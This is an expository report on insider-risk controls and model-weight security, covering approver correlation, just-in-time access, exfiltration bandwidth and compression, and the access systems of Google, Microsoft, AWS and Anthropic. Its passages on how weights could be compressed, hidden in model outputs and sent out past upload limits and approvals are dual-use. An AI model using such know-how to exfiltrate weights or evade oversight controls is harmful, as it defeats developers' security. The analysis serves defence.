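A second approver helps less when the two approvers' errors are correlated. If each misses 10% of bad requests, both miss 1% of them when their errors are independent, 3.7% when the correlation is 0.3, and 10% when they always miss the same requests, in which case the second approver adds nothing. Correlation is likely when both read the same false justification, or when the second sees the first's approval and assumes the first has checked the request.

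*AgentCity* (2026) calculates the same effect for redundant software agents that check one another's work. Three checkers that each catch half of all violations together catch 87.5% if all are honest, 75% if one is colluding, and none if two are, because colluders then have the majority. Detection averaged over the likely number of colluders falls from 80.5% with independent errors to 48% with perfectly correlated ones, slightly below the 50% that a single honest checker catches.

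If colleagues' willingness to collude is perfectly correlated, a requester gains nothing by choosing the approver instead of being assigned one at random. With a 1% chance that all twenty colleagues would collude and a 99% chance that none would, both rules fail 1% of the time. Adding approvers from the same group does not lower that rate, so the remedy is an approver from elsewhere in the company.

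A further assumption is that the second person can stop the first. Kammüller and Kerber (2020), in *Applying the Isabelle Insider Framework to Airplane Security*, examined the rule that two people must always be in an aircraft's cockpit, which airlines adopted after a copilot locked out his captain and crashed a Germanwings flight in 2015. Using software that checks mathematical proofs, they showed that the rule kept two people in the cockpit, but they could not prove that it prevented a crash until they assumed that an honest person's presence disables the attacker. For checkpoints, the equivalent assumption is that nobody can read the files by another route while the request is pending.

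Kammüller and Kerber also point out that the cockpit rule creates a risk, because the door stays open longer while two people change places. The rule is worthwhile only if this added risk is smaller than the insider risk it removes, and they conclude that nobody can reliably measure either risk. They prefer to ask which attacks a rule leaves possible. An approval rule similarly adds risk when it delays an urgent repair.

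### How long the weights take to leave

Whether a two-hour grant is long enough to copy a checkpoint depends on the connection speed. A one-terabyte checkpoint is 8 trillion bits, which take about nine days to send at 10 megabits per second, 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second, and 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second. At one gigabit per second, someone with a two-hour grant could copy 90% of the checkpoint.

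On the slower connection, a thief could copy 9 gigabytes during a two-hour grant. A thief who could read the file only during grants would need 112 of them, which would take almost three years at 0.75 grants a week. The time limit gives this protection only if the slow connection is between the thief and the storage. If Ruth's debugging machine can copy the checkpoint at full speed inside the company, the thief can send that copy out over the nine days after her grant ends. A limit on outgoing traffic therefore has to apply at the edge of the company's network, whether or not anyone holds a grant.

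Compression weakens the limit. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue that a thief can shrink weights much further than a company running the model would, because the thief would be willing to retrain the model afterwards to repair the damage. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters about sixteenfold, and after retraining it scored only 1.6 points lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. At that ratio, the one-terabyte checkpoint would take about 14 hours to copy over the slow connection instead of nine days. A model with 7 billion parameters lost nine points under milder compression, but it was retrained much less. They also found signs that still larger models compress better, but did not run full tests on them.

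Their model is the closest published one to the calculation here. They imagine a thief who controls a server that answers users' queries, and who hides pieces of the weights in replies to fake accounts. The theft takes *T* days, where *T* is the compressed size of the weights divided by the amount of hidden data that can leave each day. If the company has a probability *p* of detecting the thief on any day, he finishes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*.

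The calculation's inputs include a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, up to 200,000 fake accounts and a 0.1% daily chance of detection. If the service produces only text, an attacker would need 6,000 days to steal the uncompressed weights and would have about a 0.25% chance of success. Compressing the file to one thirty-second of its size cuts the time to 188 days and raises the chance of success to 83%.

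The daily chance of detection matters as much as the speed. At 0.1% a day, a thief who needs nine days succeeds 99% of the time, so slowing him down achieves almost nothing. At 20% a day, he succeeds about 13% of the time. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model keeps this chance fixed however much the thief sends. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) addresses this by proving, under certain trust and cryptographic assumptions, how quickly a thief could leak data through a model's outputs without triggering a flag. A thief who leaks data faster than that risks discovery.

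A company could also cap the total data that ever leaves its systems, which might prevent the theft altogether. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that this may be practical because all the text a leading model generates in its lifetime may not be vastly larger than the model, and the company could compress that text before sending it. The author, who says he is not a security expert, gives a 25% chance that such a cap could cheaply rule out theft over the network, and a 60% chance that it would be a useful defence. The cap must be tighter if a thief can compress the weights, since a 100-gigabyte limit would stop a one-terabyte file but not a copy compressed to 63 gigabytes. According to Rinberg, Anthropic has adopted upload limits.

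### Which control acts on which adversary

The two-hour limit works best against a thief in a hurry, who finds no elevated access in the stolen account and leaves or gets caught. Against a thief who waits for the account's owner to receive a grant, the company needs to discover stolen accounts faster and issue fewer grants. An approver helps only if the thief gives up waiting and requests access himself.

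An approver helps against an insider acting alone only if refusals have consequences and the insider cannot keep asking colleagues until a careless one approves the request. If the insider has an accomplice, assigning approvers at random makes the accomplice much less likely to be the approver. If the accomplice does approve the request, the limit on outgoing data still applies, but it fails if either of them can carry out a disk.

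## Google's account of removing permanent production access

Google has described in some detail how it took away its engineers' permanent access to production, the systems that serve its users. Most of these engineers are site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep services running and repair them when they fail. At a conference in Dublin in October 2019, two of them, Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), explained in *Zero Touch Prod* why the company wanted fewer people to have direct access. They began with three scenarios.

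In the first scenario, an engineer tries to shut down a service in a cluster with no user traffic, but mistypes the cluster's name and shuts the service down in a live cluster. In the second, a malicious engineer, or a thief with an engineer's credentials, disrupts a service on purpose. In the third, an engineer writes a quick, unreviewed script to restart some servers and delete old data, and a mistake with a wildcard makes it run on every machine at once.

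Zero Touch Prod is Google's project to prevent all three. It requires automation to make every change to production, unless software has checked the change beforehand or an engineer uses an audited break-glass procedure.

This gives software powers that people used to have, so the software needs limits too. Czapiński and Wolafka recommended that each automated system be able to change only the resources it manages. Each change should first pass a separate safety check, which can block the shutdown of a service that still has users or freeze all changes during an outage. A rate limit then keeps a bad change from reaching every machine at once. They conceded that automation also makes mistakes, but argued that engineers need to fix an automated system only once, whereas new people keep joining a team.

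Google's account supports the case for removing permanent access with a calculation. If each service needs 14 people to share its on-call duty, 100 services need 1,400. If each person has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage, the chance of at least one outage is under 1.4% for a single team and over 75% for all 1,400 people. The 0.1% is an assumption, and the calculation treats people's mistakes as independent. Still, it shows why a large company might worry about access that seems harmless in any one team, and the same arithmetic applies to stolen accounts.

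Google also estimated that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages in scope. Its staff classified a sample of post-mortems (the reviews that engineers write after an outage) and extrapolated to the rest. Czapiński and Wolafka added that the savings were much larger than the cost of adoption, but gave neither figure. The 13% is a judgment made in hindsight rather than a measured fall in outages, it comes from a company that was promoting the project internally, and it does not cover theft.

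Google (2019) defined "insider risk" as covering both employees who misuse their access and outsiders who have stolen an employee's credentials. A control that reduces insider risk may therefore stop only the outsiders.

### The No Persons controls

*How Google protects its production services*, last updated in June 2026, describes Google's controls on people's access to production, called No Persons, or NoPe. These controls concern production roles, the identities under which programs run on Borg, Google's cluster management system. Members of a role can read, change or delete the data it owns and run code with its authority, so permanent membership is a broad standing privilege.

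**Multi-party authorization** at Google also requires a business reason. For sufficiently sensitive services, that reason must refer to an ongoing production emergency. An insider looking for a pretext must then wait for an emergency or cause one, which is harder than inventing a ticket number. Barrett and colleagues explain how software can check such references. For example, if a support worker opens a customer's payment details and cites a case number, the software can confirm that the case belongs to that customer.

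*How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely* (Beekley and Bird, 2022), a talk by two other Google SREs, describes how approval worked on their team. An engineer sent a colleague the exact command and the reason for running it. If the colleague agreed, the engineer could run that command once. The process took about a minute. This approval was much narrower than the two-hour grant that Ruth received, and the colleague knew exactly what the engineer would run. However, the colleague was usually from the same team and the engineer apparently chose whom to ask, which is the weakest arrangement against an insider with an accomplice.

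**Safe proxies** are tools that run a limited set of commands for people who have no direct access. Google's case study describes one called Tool Proxy. An engineer who wants to stop a program in production types the usual command with a prefix that sends it to the proxy. The proxy records the request and checks that the engineer belongs to the administrators' group. Because the command is sensitive, the proxy then waits for approval from someone in a second group before running it and returning the output. The servers refuse direct connections except in an emergency, so the engineer can't bypass the proxy by leaving out the prefix.

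How much a proxy limits people depends on its policy. In Google's sample policy, administrators can run one tool with any options, so the approver is the main check on what the command does. A stricter policy could require approval for deletions but not for harmless commands, such as listing how much memory a service uses. Czapiński and Wolafka also recommended limiting the rate of queries, so that nobody can use a proxy to copy user data in bulk.

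After Ruth's grant expired, her debugging machine still held a copy of the checkpoint. A safe proxy could prevent this. If her company built one that reported the range of values in each layer of a model, Ruth could find the fault from those numbers, and the weights would never leave the storage system. The designers would have to choose the proxy's commands carefully, because a command that printed any requested part of the file would let someone copy all of it piece by piece. Someone would also have to write a new command for each new kind of analysis, which researchers may need often.

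Google acknowledges several drawbacks. Proxies cost money to maintain, their policies can contain errors, and engineers may resent them. Work can stop if the proxy or something it depends on fails, so Google runs several copies. An attacker might also take over the proxy. Google says this is less dangerous than it sounds because the proxy acts under the identity of whoever sent the command and has no high privileges of its own. The attacker could probably still tamper with commands that administrators send through it.

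Google's **access on demand** is JIT elevation into a production role, and it always requires a second person's approval. A grant typically lasts less than a day, which could be far longer than the Cloud Security Alliance recommends for routine changes. But Google says grants are "exceedingly rare" for its most sensitive roles, because safe proxies have largely removed the need for them.

If that is true, the rarity of grants probably protects Google more than the time limit does, at least against a thief who waits in a stolen account for the next grant. If the forty engineers at Ruth's company shared one grant a month instead of thirty a week, the thief's average wait would rise from about nine days to more than three years.

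Google **audits grants of direct access after the fact**, partly to keep them rare. Reviewers ask why the existing tools were not enough and use the answer to improve them. A security team checks every grant for foundational services, a small set that includes the login and access-granting systems. Google also monitors grants in real time for signs that someone has taken over an account.

Barrett and colleagues describe how teams and a central group can share the review of emergency access. A team might go through the past week's cases at its regular meeting, because close colleagues can tell when someone keeps opening a resource that the job doesn't require. The central group looks for patterns across teams and can set alerts that few people know about. Barrett and colleagues warn that reviewers can end up approving cases without scrutiny if the culture doesn't take audits seriously.

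Beekley and Bird give the best adoption figure. Their team ranked the ways of changing production from most to least preferred: full automation, a tool that guides a person through fixed steps, a command that a colleague approves, and break-glass access. Engineers had to use the highest-ranked option that would work. After the team began enforcing this policy at the start of 2022, its use of colleague-approved commands fell by half compared with the previous year.

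Google's account doesn't give the number of commands or say how often the team used the emergency route, so some work may have moved there. The writers also stress that they are describing only their own teams. They chose to keep some manual access. A few credentials that the team must replace periodically involve other teams' systems. Automating their replacement would save perhaps a couple of hours a year, so a person still does it with a colleague's approval.

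### Retiring SSH in stages

Shell access, usually over SSH, is especially hard to limit because it lets a person run any command their account allows. Google used to administer its machines this way. With Borg, most engineers no longer needed to log in to individual machines, but Google says the access persisted because engineers sometimes needed it to find faults, it was useful for teaching, and it might be the only thing that worked in a disaster.

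Google first brought SSH under central control with HIBA, a system it open-sourced in September 2021, according to Google's *Announcing HIBA* (2021). The target machine and a central proxy both log each connection attempt. Software also checks the commands people run for signs of malicious behavior.

Google concedes that this kind of detection works only after the fact and that a user can evade it or disguise commands. Barrett and colleagues say that a knowledgeable insider can easily bypass many session-recording tools. Even a complete transcript can be hard to review, because some programs redraw the whole screen, so a reviewer has to replay the session to see what the user saw.

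Google then ended unilateral shell access for most staff. Developers kept it on test machines that do not run production services. For production, Google gave teams different replacements depending on how predictable their work was.

Teams that always ran the same few commands received narrow interfaces that each perform one defined task and return data in a fixed format. Google prefers these because they are the safest and the easiest to audit. For example, instead of logging in to check a disk, an engineer could send a request that returns only the disk's condition.

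Google gave a safe proxy to teams that couldn't predict which commands they would need. A program on each machine accepts commands only from this proxy, which a security team runs. The proxy can check the command's options, how often the person has run it, the stated reason and whether a colleague has approved. If an unexpected fault requires a command that no playbook covers, an engineer can still run it with approval.

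A few teams that work on the lowest layers of Google's infrastructure still have shell access, but someone else must authorize it. SREs can also get emergency shell access to a machine if they give a reason and get approval. In these cases the approver authorizes a whole session rather than a single command.

The last exception is for lockouts, when Google allows one person to open a shell without anyone's approval. Google creates the SSH keys for this through a separate process that auditors can check, keeps them offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and records a full transcript whenever someone uses one. The keys have to work without the approval system, since that may be what has failed. HIBA is similarly suitable as a last resort, according to its project page, because each machine decides whether to admit a user based on the user's certificate and the machine's own identity, without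 contacting another service. Google does not say whether its lockout keys rely on HIBA.

These keys are a standing privilege, though they are hard to reach. Their security depends on who can get to the hardware, and Google does not disclose how many people can or whether one person could do so alone. A safe that takes two people to open would preserve some of the protection of multi-party authorization even if every computer used for approvals were down.

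### Why reviewed software is part of access control

All these controls would be easy to avoid if an engineer could put any program into production. Programs on Borg run under a service's identity, which may have permanent permission to read sensitive data. A dishonest engineer could write a program that copies the data and run it under that identity. The engineer would need no grant, and the logs would show a service reading data it reads every day.

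Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes the system of the same name (BAB), which Google uses to check software before it runs. At least one engineer other than the author reviews most new code. An isolated system then builds the program and signs a record of the source code it used. When someone tries to start the program, BAB checks whether it meets the policy for that service. If it does, Borg gives the program the cryptographic credentials it needs to prove its identity to other services. A program that fails the check does not start, even if the person who submitted it was otherwise entitled to run it.

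By default, the program's settings must also go through review. Otherwise, an engineer could take an approved backup program and change its destination to their own server. Changing a service's BAB policy also requires a review, which makes it harder for one person to get around the policy by weakening it first.

BAB would not be enough on its own either. Czapiński and Wolafka pointed out that an engineer who can run only reviewed software could still shut a service down, or go back to an old version that passed review but has a known security flaw. Google therefore needs controls on what people do in production as well as on the software they run there.

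BAB also lets developers run unreviewed code in an emergency by setting a flag and giving a reason. BAB then keeps a reference to a snapshot of the code and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service. Google does not mention any approval before the code runs, so on ordinary services one person may be able to run unreviewed code and be held accountable afterwards. But Google also says that nobody can act alone on foundational services, even in an emergency, except during a lockout. If so, the flag must either be unavailable on those services or require approval there.

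Some software always runs under weaker rules. Services with no access to sensitive data can turn BAB off, and others can do so in rare cases with an approved exception. To reduce the danger, Google runs these programs on separate machines from sensitive services unless they are sandboxed. Google also says that reviewing code before every run does not suit iterative machine learning work and that "alternative controls" compensate, but it does not describe those controls. This omission matters to anyone who wants to copy Google's approach to protect model weights, because researchers who train models constantly change and rerun their code.

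*How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) explains that Google first used these checks to record violations without blocking them. This avoided disrupting production, but meant staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. Google now usually enforces the rules on new projects almost from the start. Borg launches more than four billion containers (packaged programs) a week, too many for people to check by hand.

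### Services that are not yet at the highest level

In the June 2024 version of its document on production services, Google said that "many" services besides the foundational ones used the highest levels of NoPe and BAB. By June 2026, it had changed this to "most production services". The new wording suggests progress, but Google gives no percentage in either version and does not claim to use these levels everywhere.

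The 2026 version also mentions a risk register that lists approved exceptions and the business reason for each. It adds that Google disables core dumps, which are copies of a program's memory saved when the program crashes. These files can contain powerful keys, and anyone who could read them might gain access without requesting it. Google accepts that disabling them makes faults harder to find.

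The rules for emergencies also appear to have become stricter. In 2019, Czapiński and Wolafka proposed that if the approval system failed, an engineer could give a reason and act alone, which would probably alert security staff. In 2022, Beekley and Bird said that nobody on their team had "ambient unilateral access", meaning the ability to act alone at any time, but they kept an emergency route for when the approval system was unavailable. By 2024, Google was saying that even emergency access to foundational services needed another person's approval, except in a lockout. The three accounts cover different services, so they don't establish that any particular team changed its rules.

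### Customers' data and what outsiders can check

In *Privileged access in Google Cloud*, last updated in February 2025, Google says that its staff have no access by default to the data customers store in its cloud. To get access, they need a trusted device, a physical security key and a reason, such as a support ticket, that software evaluates. Support staff usually see only less sensitive information, such as the name of a storage folder.

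Google's wording on whether a second employee must always approve access is inconsistent. Google (2020) said that this was necessary "in some cases" and that acting alone should be extremely difficult. In the 2025 document, Google says that staff cannot access customer data without another person's approval, but its list of conditions includes a colleague's approval only "if required by the tools". On a shorter page for customers, Google still describes access by one person alone as "extremely difficult" rather than impossible. Google may well have tightened its controls since 2020, but a customer could not establish from these documents that every access needs two people.

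Customers can add their own approval step through a service called Access Approval, which requires Google's administrators to ask them before accessing their data to provide support. During an outage, however, engineers can use tools that access the data directly, without the customer's approval, to restore the service quickly. The tools record what the engineers do and why, and Google's security response team audits the access. An attacker or insider who could make a routine request look like part of an outage would avoid the customer's check, but Google would still audit the access.

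A customer who wants more control can keep the encryption keys outside Google's systems and require a justification each time Google uses them. Google says its staff then need the customer's approval to decrypt stored data. This should be harder to override than a setting in Google's own software, but if the key system fails, the customer may also be unable to use the data.

Another service, Access Transparency, gives customers a log of administrative access by Google staff. Customers can compare it with their own support requests and question any entry that doesn't match one. The log covers only certain services, and because Google produces it, it might not reveal an employee who had bypassed the logging.

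Neither the regular independent audits of Google's cloud products nor HIBA's published source code lets the public check how the controls perform from day to day. Google has not published how many grants it issues, how many requests approvers refuse, how many services are in the risk register or how often anyone has used a lockout key. Annual totals would probably be of little use to an attacker and would let outsiders judge whether grants are as rare as Google says.

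## Microsoft's and Amazon's accounts of operator access

Microsoft and Amazon have the same problem as Google because their engineers maintain servers that hold other companies' data. Microsoft's solution resembles Google's. Its engineers request access, and a system called Lockbox controls whether they get it and for how long. Amazon says it designed the servers it rents out so that its staff cannot log in to them, even with approval.

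### How Lockbox began and what it requires now

Lockbox started as a tool for faster repairs. According to iTnews' *Microsoft automates cloud access management for engineers*, Raj Rajagopalan, a new engineer, was on call for Microsoft's online Office service in early 2010 when an alarm went off at about 3 a.m. He needed to restart some systems but didn't have permission, and neither did the operations staff he phoned until an incident manager gave approval. Rajagopalan and two colleagues then built Lockbox at weekends.

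The Office team later replaced its engineers' permanent rights with temporary ones they had to request. Engineers could also start some repairs through Lockbox without gaining extra permissions, much as they can with Google's safe proxies. Software apparently approved ordinary requests, and only unusual ones went to a manager. Rajagopalan said repairs became much faster, which is plausible because Lockbox replaced a chain of late-night phone calls. But he was describing his own tool, and iTnews gives no figures.

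Microsoft's current rules again require a manager's approval before engineers can connect to any Microsoft 365 system. Microsoft says engineers must also be eligible for a service team account, belong to the Lockbox role for that kind of work, have a legitimate business reason, stay within the scope of their work and request no more than the maximum time. Lockbox then grants access for the specific action requested and revokes it when the time runs out. Microsoft does not state the maximum time or the share of requests that managers refuse.

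Software can check the role, the time and probably the scope against its records, but the manager has to judge the reason. If the approver is always the engineer's own manager, a dishonest engineer can't ask one colleague after another until a careless one approves the request. But a manager who approves everything weakens the control for a whole team, and a dishonest manager can knowingly approve an engineer's improper requests. Managers also approve membership of Lockbox roles, so the same person might control both who holds a role and which of their requests are approved.

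Human approval is less certain on Azure, Microsoft's general cloud platform. Microsoft says that a request "might also include" approval by someone inside the company, such as a support lead, depending on the rule that applies, so some requests may need only a software check. Microsoft still describes both services as having zero standing access.

### The laptop, the gateway and the permitted commands

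Even with an approved request, an engineer at Microsoft can open a remote desktop session only from a secure admin workstation (SAW), a laptop that Microsoft's suppliers build for this purpose. The laptop has no working USB ports and no email, runs only applications on an approved list, and limits web browsing. Microsoft checks these laptops periodically and automatically disables any that don't meet its current security rules.

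The engineer connects from the SAW to a gateway, which requires a physical smart card and encrypts the connection. Engineers have no permissions on the gateway. They can use only one gateway at a time and open only one session on each server behind it. The gateway disconnects a session after 15 minutes of inactivity and signs the engineer out after 24 hours.

Under these restrictions, a thief with a stolen password would also need the card and an approved laptop. The laptop is also harder to take over, because the thief can't send it a malicious email attachment. Barrett and colleagues' warning about an attacker who controls both the requester's and the approver's computers still applies in part, because Microsoft does not say that managers must use a hardened device to approve requests, and the early version of Lockbox had a phone app for approvals.

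The second way in is Remote PowerShell, a command-line tool. Engineers can run only the commands allowed by the access Lockbox has granted them. In Microsoft's example, an engineer might be able to run the command that looks up a mailbox but not the one that changes it. This restriction, called just-enough access, limits the harm an engineer can do by mistake or on purpose.

Engineers must already be authorized for read-only debugging access to the production environment to use this tool. Microsoft doesn't say whether that authorization is temporary. If it is permanent, it is a weak form of standing access. Microsoft could still claim zero standing access, because it defines the term by privileged rights.

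By April 2025, Microsoft had deployed 98,000 hardened devices for access to sensitive production environments, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025). If most users have only one device, tens of thousands of people are equipped to work in production. Even if none of them has standing privilege, someone recruiting insiders would have a large group to choose from. The devices prevent insiders from copying data to a USB stick but otherwise do little against them, because insiders already have the devices.

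### When the customer must also approve

Customer Lockbox lets a customer decide whether a Microsoft engineer may see its data. Suppose Ruth's company keeps its checkpoints in Azure storage, and a fault makes one of them unreadable. She opens a support ticket. If the support engineer can't solve the problem with standard tools, the engineer asks Microsoft for temporary access. If the work requires direct access to the company's data, the company receives an email with a link to the request. Someone at the company can read the ticket and approve or deny access. If nobody responds within four days, the request expires and the engineer doesn't get access.

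The subscription's owners or holders of a special approver role can approve a request, as can the company's Global Administrators if it covers the whole directory. Azure recognizes only roles that are active before it starts to process the request, which creates a problem for companies that have removed their own standing privilege. If every owner at Ruth's company has to activate the role through PIM, and none has done so when the request arrives, nobody can approve it. A company could avoid this by giving a few people the approver role permanently, which should be less dangerous than leaving them as permanent owners.

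The Microsoft 365 version requires a licence, and both a Microsoft manager and a customer administrator must approve each request. The Azure version is free to customers with a suitable support plan. Miller (2026), in *Azure Lockbox Helps Customers Control Data Access by Microsoft*, points out that this requirement may exclude customers who buy Azure support from another company.

On Azure, Microsoft lists several situations in which engineers may see data without asking the customer:

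- Engineers can bypass the request in an emergency to restore a service, prevent the loss or corruption of data, or investigate a security or abuse incident.
- An engineer may see data by accident, for example while capturing network traffic to find a fault.
- Legal demands from outside Microsoft, such as government warrants, follow a separate process.

Microsoft calls the emergencies rare and says most don't require access to customer data, but gives no count. It also says outside auditors validate the controls on its access to data in its core services. The emergency exception is a weakness that Google's Access Approval shares.

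Miller recommends that customers first manage their own encryption keys properly, then use Customer Lockbox to add approval and an audit trail. He also advises sending each request only to the person responsible for that subscription, because people who receive too many alerts stop reading them carefully.

### What the Secure Future Initiative's figures measure

Microsoft reports its internal security work through the Secure Future Initiative (SFI), a company-wide programme covering six areas. According to TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism*, all six relate at least partly to the Midnight Blizzard intrusion, which Microsoft disclosed in 2024.

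Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) lists 28 objectives, of which five were nearing completion and twelve had made significant progress. In the *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three had reached their target, three were nearing completion and twelve had made significant progress. The objectives range from encryption to network equipment, so you can't tell from these totals how far Microsoft has reduced permanent access.

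In November 2025, Microsoft said its SFI "high-privilege reduction program" was 78% complete. This figure is easy to misread because the programme concerns applications rather than human operators. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft eliminates high-privilege access flaws in Microsoft 365* (2025) explains that high-privilege access lets an application impersonate users and open their content without proper proof of who is asking. For example, a calendar service might be able to read anyone's mailbox whether or not the owner was using the service. An attacker who took over that service could read the mail without submitting a request to Lockbox.

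Microsoft says it has moved "thousands of applications" to narrower permissions, but it doesn't give the total or say whether the 78% counts applications, permissions or planned tasks. The figure therefore does not mean that 78% of Microsoft's engineers have lost their standing privilege. If it counts applications and the programme covers 5,000, then 1,100 remain, and an attacker may need only one. Tech Newsday reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had removed such access across Microsoft 365, addressing more than 1,000 cases. The 78% figure came later and presumably has a wider scope.

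Microsoft states on its November 2025 progress page that it has reduced people's standing administrative access and now requires JIT elevation. The statement appears under an objective on access to source code and engineering systems, so it may not cover all production systems, and Microsoft gives no figures with it.

The table shows what someone would need to know to interpret the main figures.

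| Reported result | Date | What it concerns | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98,000 hardened devices | April 2025 | Devices for production access | How many people need one |
| 78% of high-privilege reduction complete | November 2025 | Applications | The total, and the unit counted |
| Standing administrative access "reduced" | November 2025 | People's access to engineering systems | Any figure |
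| 98.7% cross-boundary credential isolation | July 2026 | Secrets that could open a second tenant or cloud | How many secrets there are |
| 99.97% phishing-resistant authentication | July 2026 | Pairs of users and devices | How many pairs there are |

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), a summary of the July report, provides the last two figures but does not update the 78% or give a figure for people with standing access. The two figures suggest progress. Credential isolation had been about 94% in April 2025 and 98% that November. Isolation matters because an attacker can use a secret left in one environment to enter another. Strong authentication matters too, but an engineer can pass every authentication check and still have permanent rights.

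Microsoft says in *Operationalizing security* that it carefully validates SFI metrics before publishing them, but it doesn't mention any outside check. The number of people who hold a powerful role with no end date would be a more useful figure. Microsoft sells software that can list these people for its customers, so it could probably produce the same list for itself.

### Amazon's servers without a login

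AWS rents out virtual machines through a service called EC2. Each physical server, or host, can run virtual machines for several customers. Software called a hypervisor keeps these machines apart, and administrators of an ordinary hypervisor can usually reach everything on the host.

AWS's Nitro System moves much of the server's control onto separate cards that Amazon designs, leaving a very small hypervisor. Liguori, a vice-president at AWS, says in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that the system has no equivalent of a "root" user, the account that can normally do anything on a computer.

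AWS claims that no system or person can log in to a Nitro host, read the memory of a customer's virtual machine, or read customer data on encrypted disks. Staff can maintain a host only by sending it commands from a fixed set, none of which returns customer data. AWSInsider (2024) reported that AWS also applied the claim to machines with specialized AI chips, including those with graphics processors. If the claim is correct, an AWS engineer could not copy a customer's model weights while they were loaded on such a machine.

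Amazon still has to control who sends the maintenance commands, and uses something close to JIT elevation to do it. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023) describes tokens that identify the operator, work only on certain hosts and expire quickly. Quotas limit how many hosts someone can affect in a given period. The hosts check the operator's rights themselves, and AWS logs and monitors the commands. Redford and Kuan say that someone who misused this access could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure.

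The design also allows no emergency procedures that would bypass these protections. This is Amazon's most distinctive claim, because Google and Microsoft both keep a way to access customers' data in an emergency.

The claim covers EC2 hosts and encrypted disks, so customers can't assume that it applies to every AWS service. It also doesn't cover access by the customer's own staff. If Ruth's company moved its training to Nitro machines, all forty engineers could still have permanent access to the checkpoints. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* suggests that customers with very sensitive data build machine images that shut out their own operators too.

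### What the outside review checked

Redford and Kuan work for NCC Group, a British security firm that AWS hired in late 2022 to review the design. They examined seven claims, including that no employee can log in to a host, that AWS logs every use of the maintenance commands, and that no employee can put code directly onto a host. They concluded that the design fully supported all seven.

Redford and Kuan reached this conclusion from documents, demonstrations by screen sharing and interviews with senior Nitro engineers. They did no hands-on testing and did not examine in depth how AWS had built particular components. The review excluded the hypervisor, the Nitro cards, the software on those cards and physical security. They state that they can't vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or confirm that the real system matches the design.

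Liguori's post quotes the main finding with its qualifier, "as a matter of design", but its title refers to "independent affirmation" of what the system can do. The review is good evidence that AWS has a coherent design with no planned back door, but much weaker evidence that an attacker couldn't find an accidental one, since a flaw in the hypervisor could let them reach memory without using any of the maintenance commands.

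Redford and Kuan also argue that AWS staff have no business reason to read customers' data, and that everyone authorized to change the software has an interest in keeping unauthorized functions out. That is true of most staff, but someone who has been bribed or threatened has other incentives. Their stronger argument is that AWS's development process would stop any one operator or developer from adding an unauthorized function.

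AWS as a company can still change the software. Redford and Kuan say their review gives no assurance about future changes that AWS chooses or is forced to make. AWS has since offered customers other forms of assurance, including legally binding limits on operator access in its service terms and a new technical paper on a component called the Nitro Isolation Engine (AWS, 2026). A contract gives customers a remedy if AWS breaks its promise, but they would first have to discover the breach.

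### What each approach costs in repairs

Lockbox lets an engineer examine a fault on the affected system, and its main drawback is the wait for approval. A manager may answer in minutes, but a customer has up to four days. Microsoft also has to supply and maintain special laptops, gateways and smart cards. It publishes no repair times that would show how much these steps slow its engineers.

Amazon's engineers can't examine a running host in the same way. AWS concedes that in rare cases they therefore can't find a subtle fault in place, and must work with the customer, at the customer's request, to reproduce it on Nitro hardware that does not serve customers. This could be slow if the fault appears only under a heavy load or with particular data. The customer may also have to create a copy of its workload without sensitive data, because the real one would give AWS's engineers the data that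 the design keeps from them. AWS says the difficulty of debugging running hosts means it has to test its systems to a very high standard before release.

The difference partly reflects what the companies sell. AWS can run a virtual machine without knowing what is inside it, and can replace a host that fails. A company that runs an email service sometimes has to repair a customer's mailbox, which may require someone to look at the contents. Amazon's approach is safer against a patient attacker or an insider with a dishonest manager, because no approval can give anyone access to the data. But a service can adopt it only if its staff can work without the data even when something goes wrong.

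A company that trains AI models has both kinds of system. Servers that answer users' questions need the weights in memory, but their operators rarely need to read the weights, so the company could build those servers without a login and replace any that failed. Ruth's work is harder to separate from the weights. She could try to reproduce the fault in a small model that isn't worth stealing, but if it occurs only in the full-size model, she will need access to the checkpoint or a safe proxy.

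## What AI developers disclose about access to model weights

Ruth's company is fictional, but Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of the rules they apply to people in her position. Both say that access to sensitive model weights requires someone else's approval and expires after a set time. In August 2026, both said they had been reducing standing access, so some must have remained alongside the approval systems they had described earlier.

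### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASL). It activated the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed this level of protection, but could not rule it out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls, most of them only in summary.

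At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get authorization from a second party at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. This is just-in-time elevation with multi-party authorization. Anthropic says these controls make a single stolen account less likely to expose the weights and leave less activity to monitor. But the company does not say how long permission lasts, how many people may request it, who chooses the approver or how often approvers refuse. The choice of approver matters most if an insider has an accomplice who could approve the request.

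Anthropic considers its limits on outgoing traffic more unusual. They restrict how fast data can leave the environments where the weights are stored, which helps the defender because the weights are so large. In May 2025, Anthropic called the limits preliminary and expected to lower them until even a thief who had broken into other systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights undetected. This implies that the limits were not yet that low. To set them, the company had already had to learn how data was leaving its systems. Anthropic doesn't publish the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

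Anthropic also tightened its rules for code that affects security. Some changes need extra reviews, and engineers must sign their changes cryptographically. As at Google, this makes it harder for someone to weaken the access system instead of requesting access. Anthropic's model, Claude, helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

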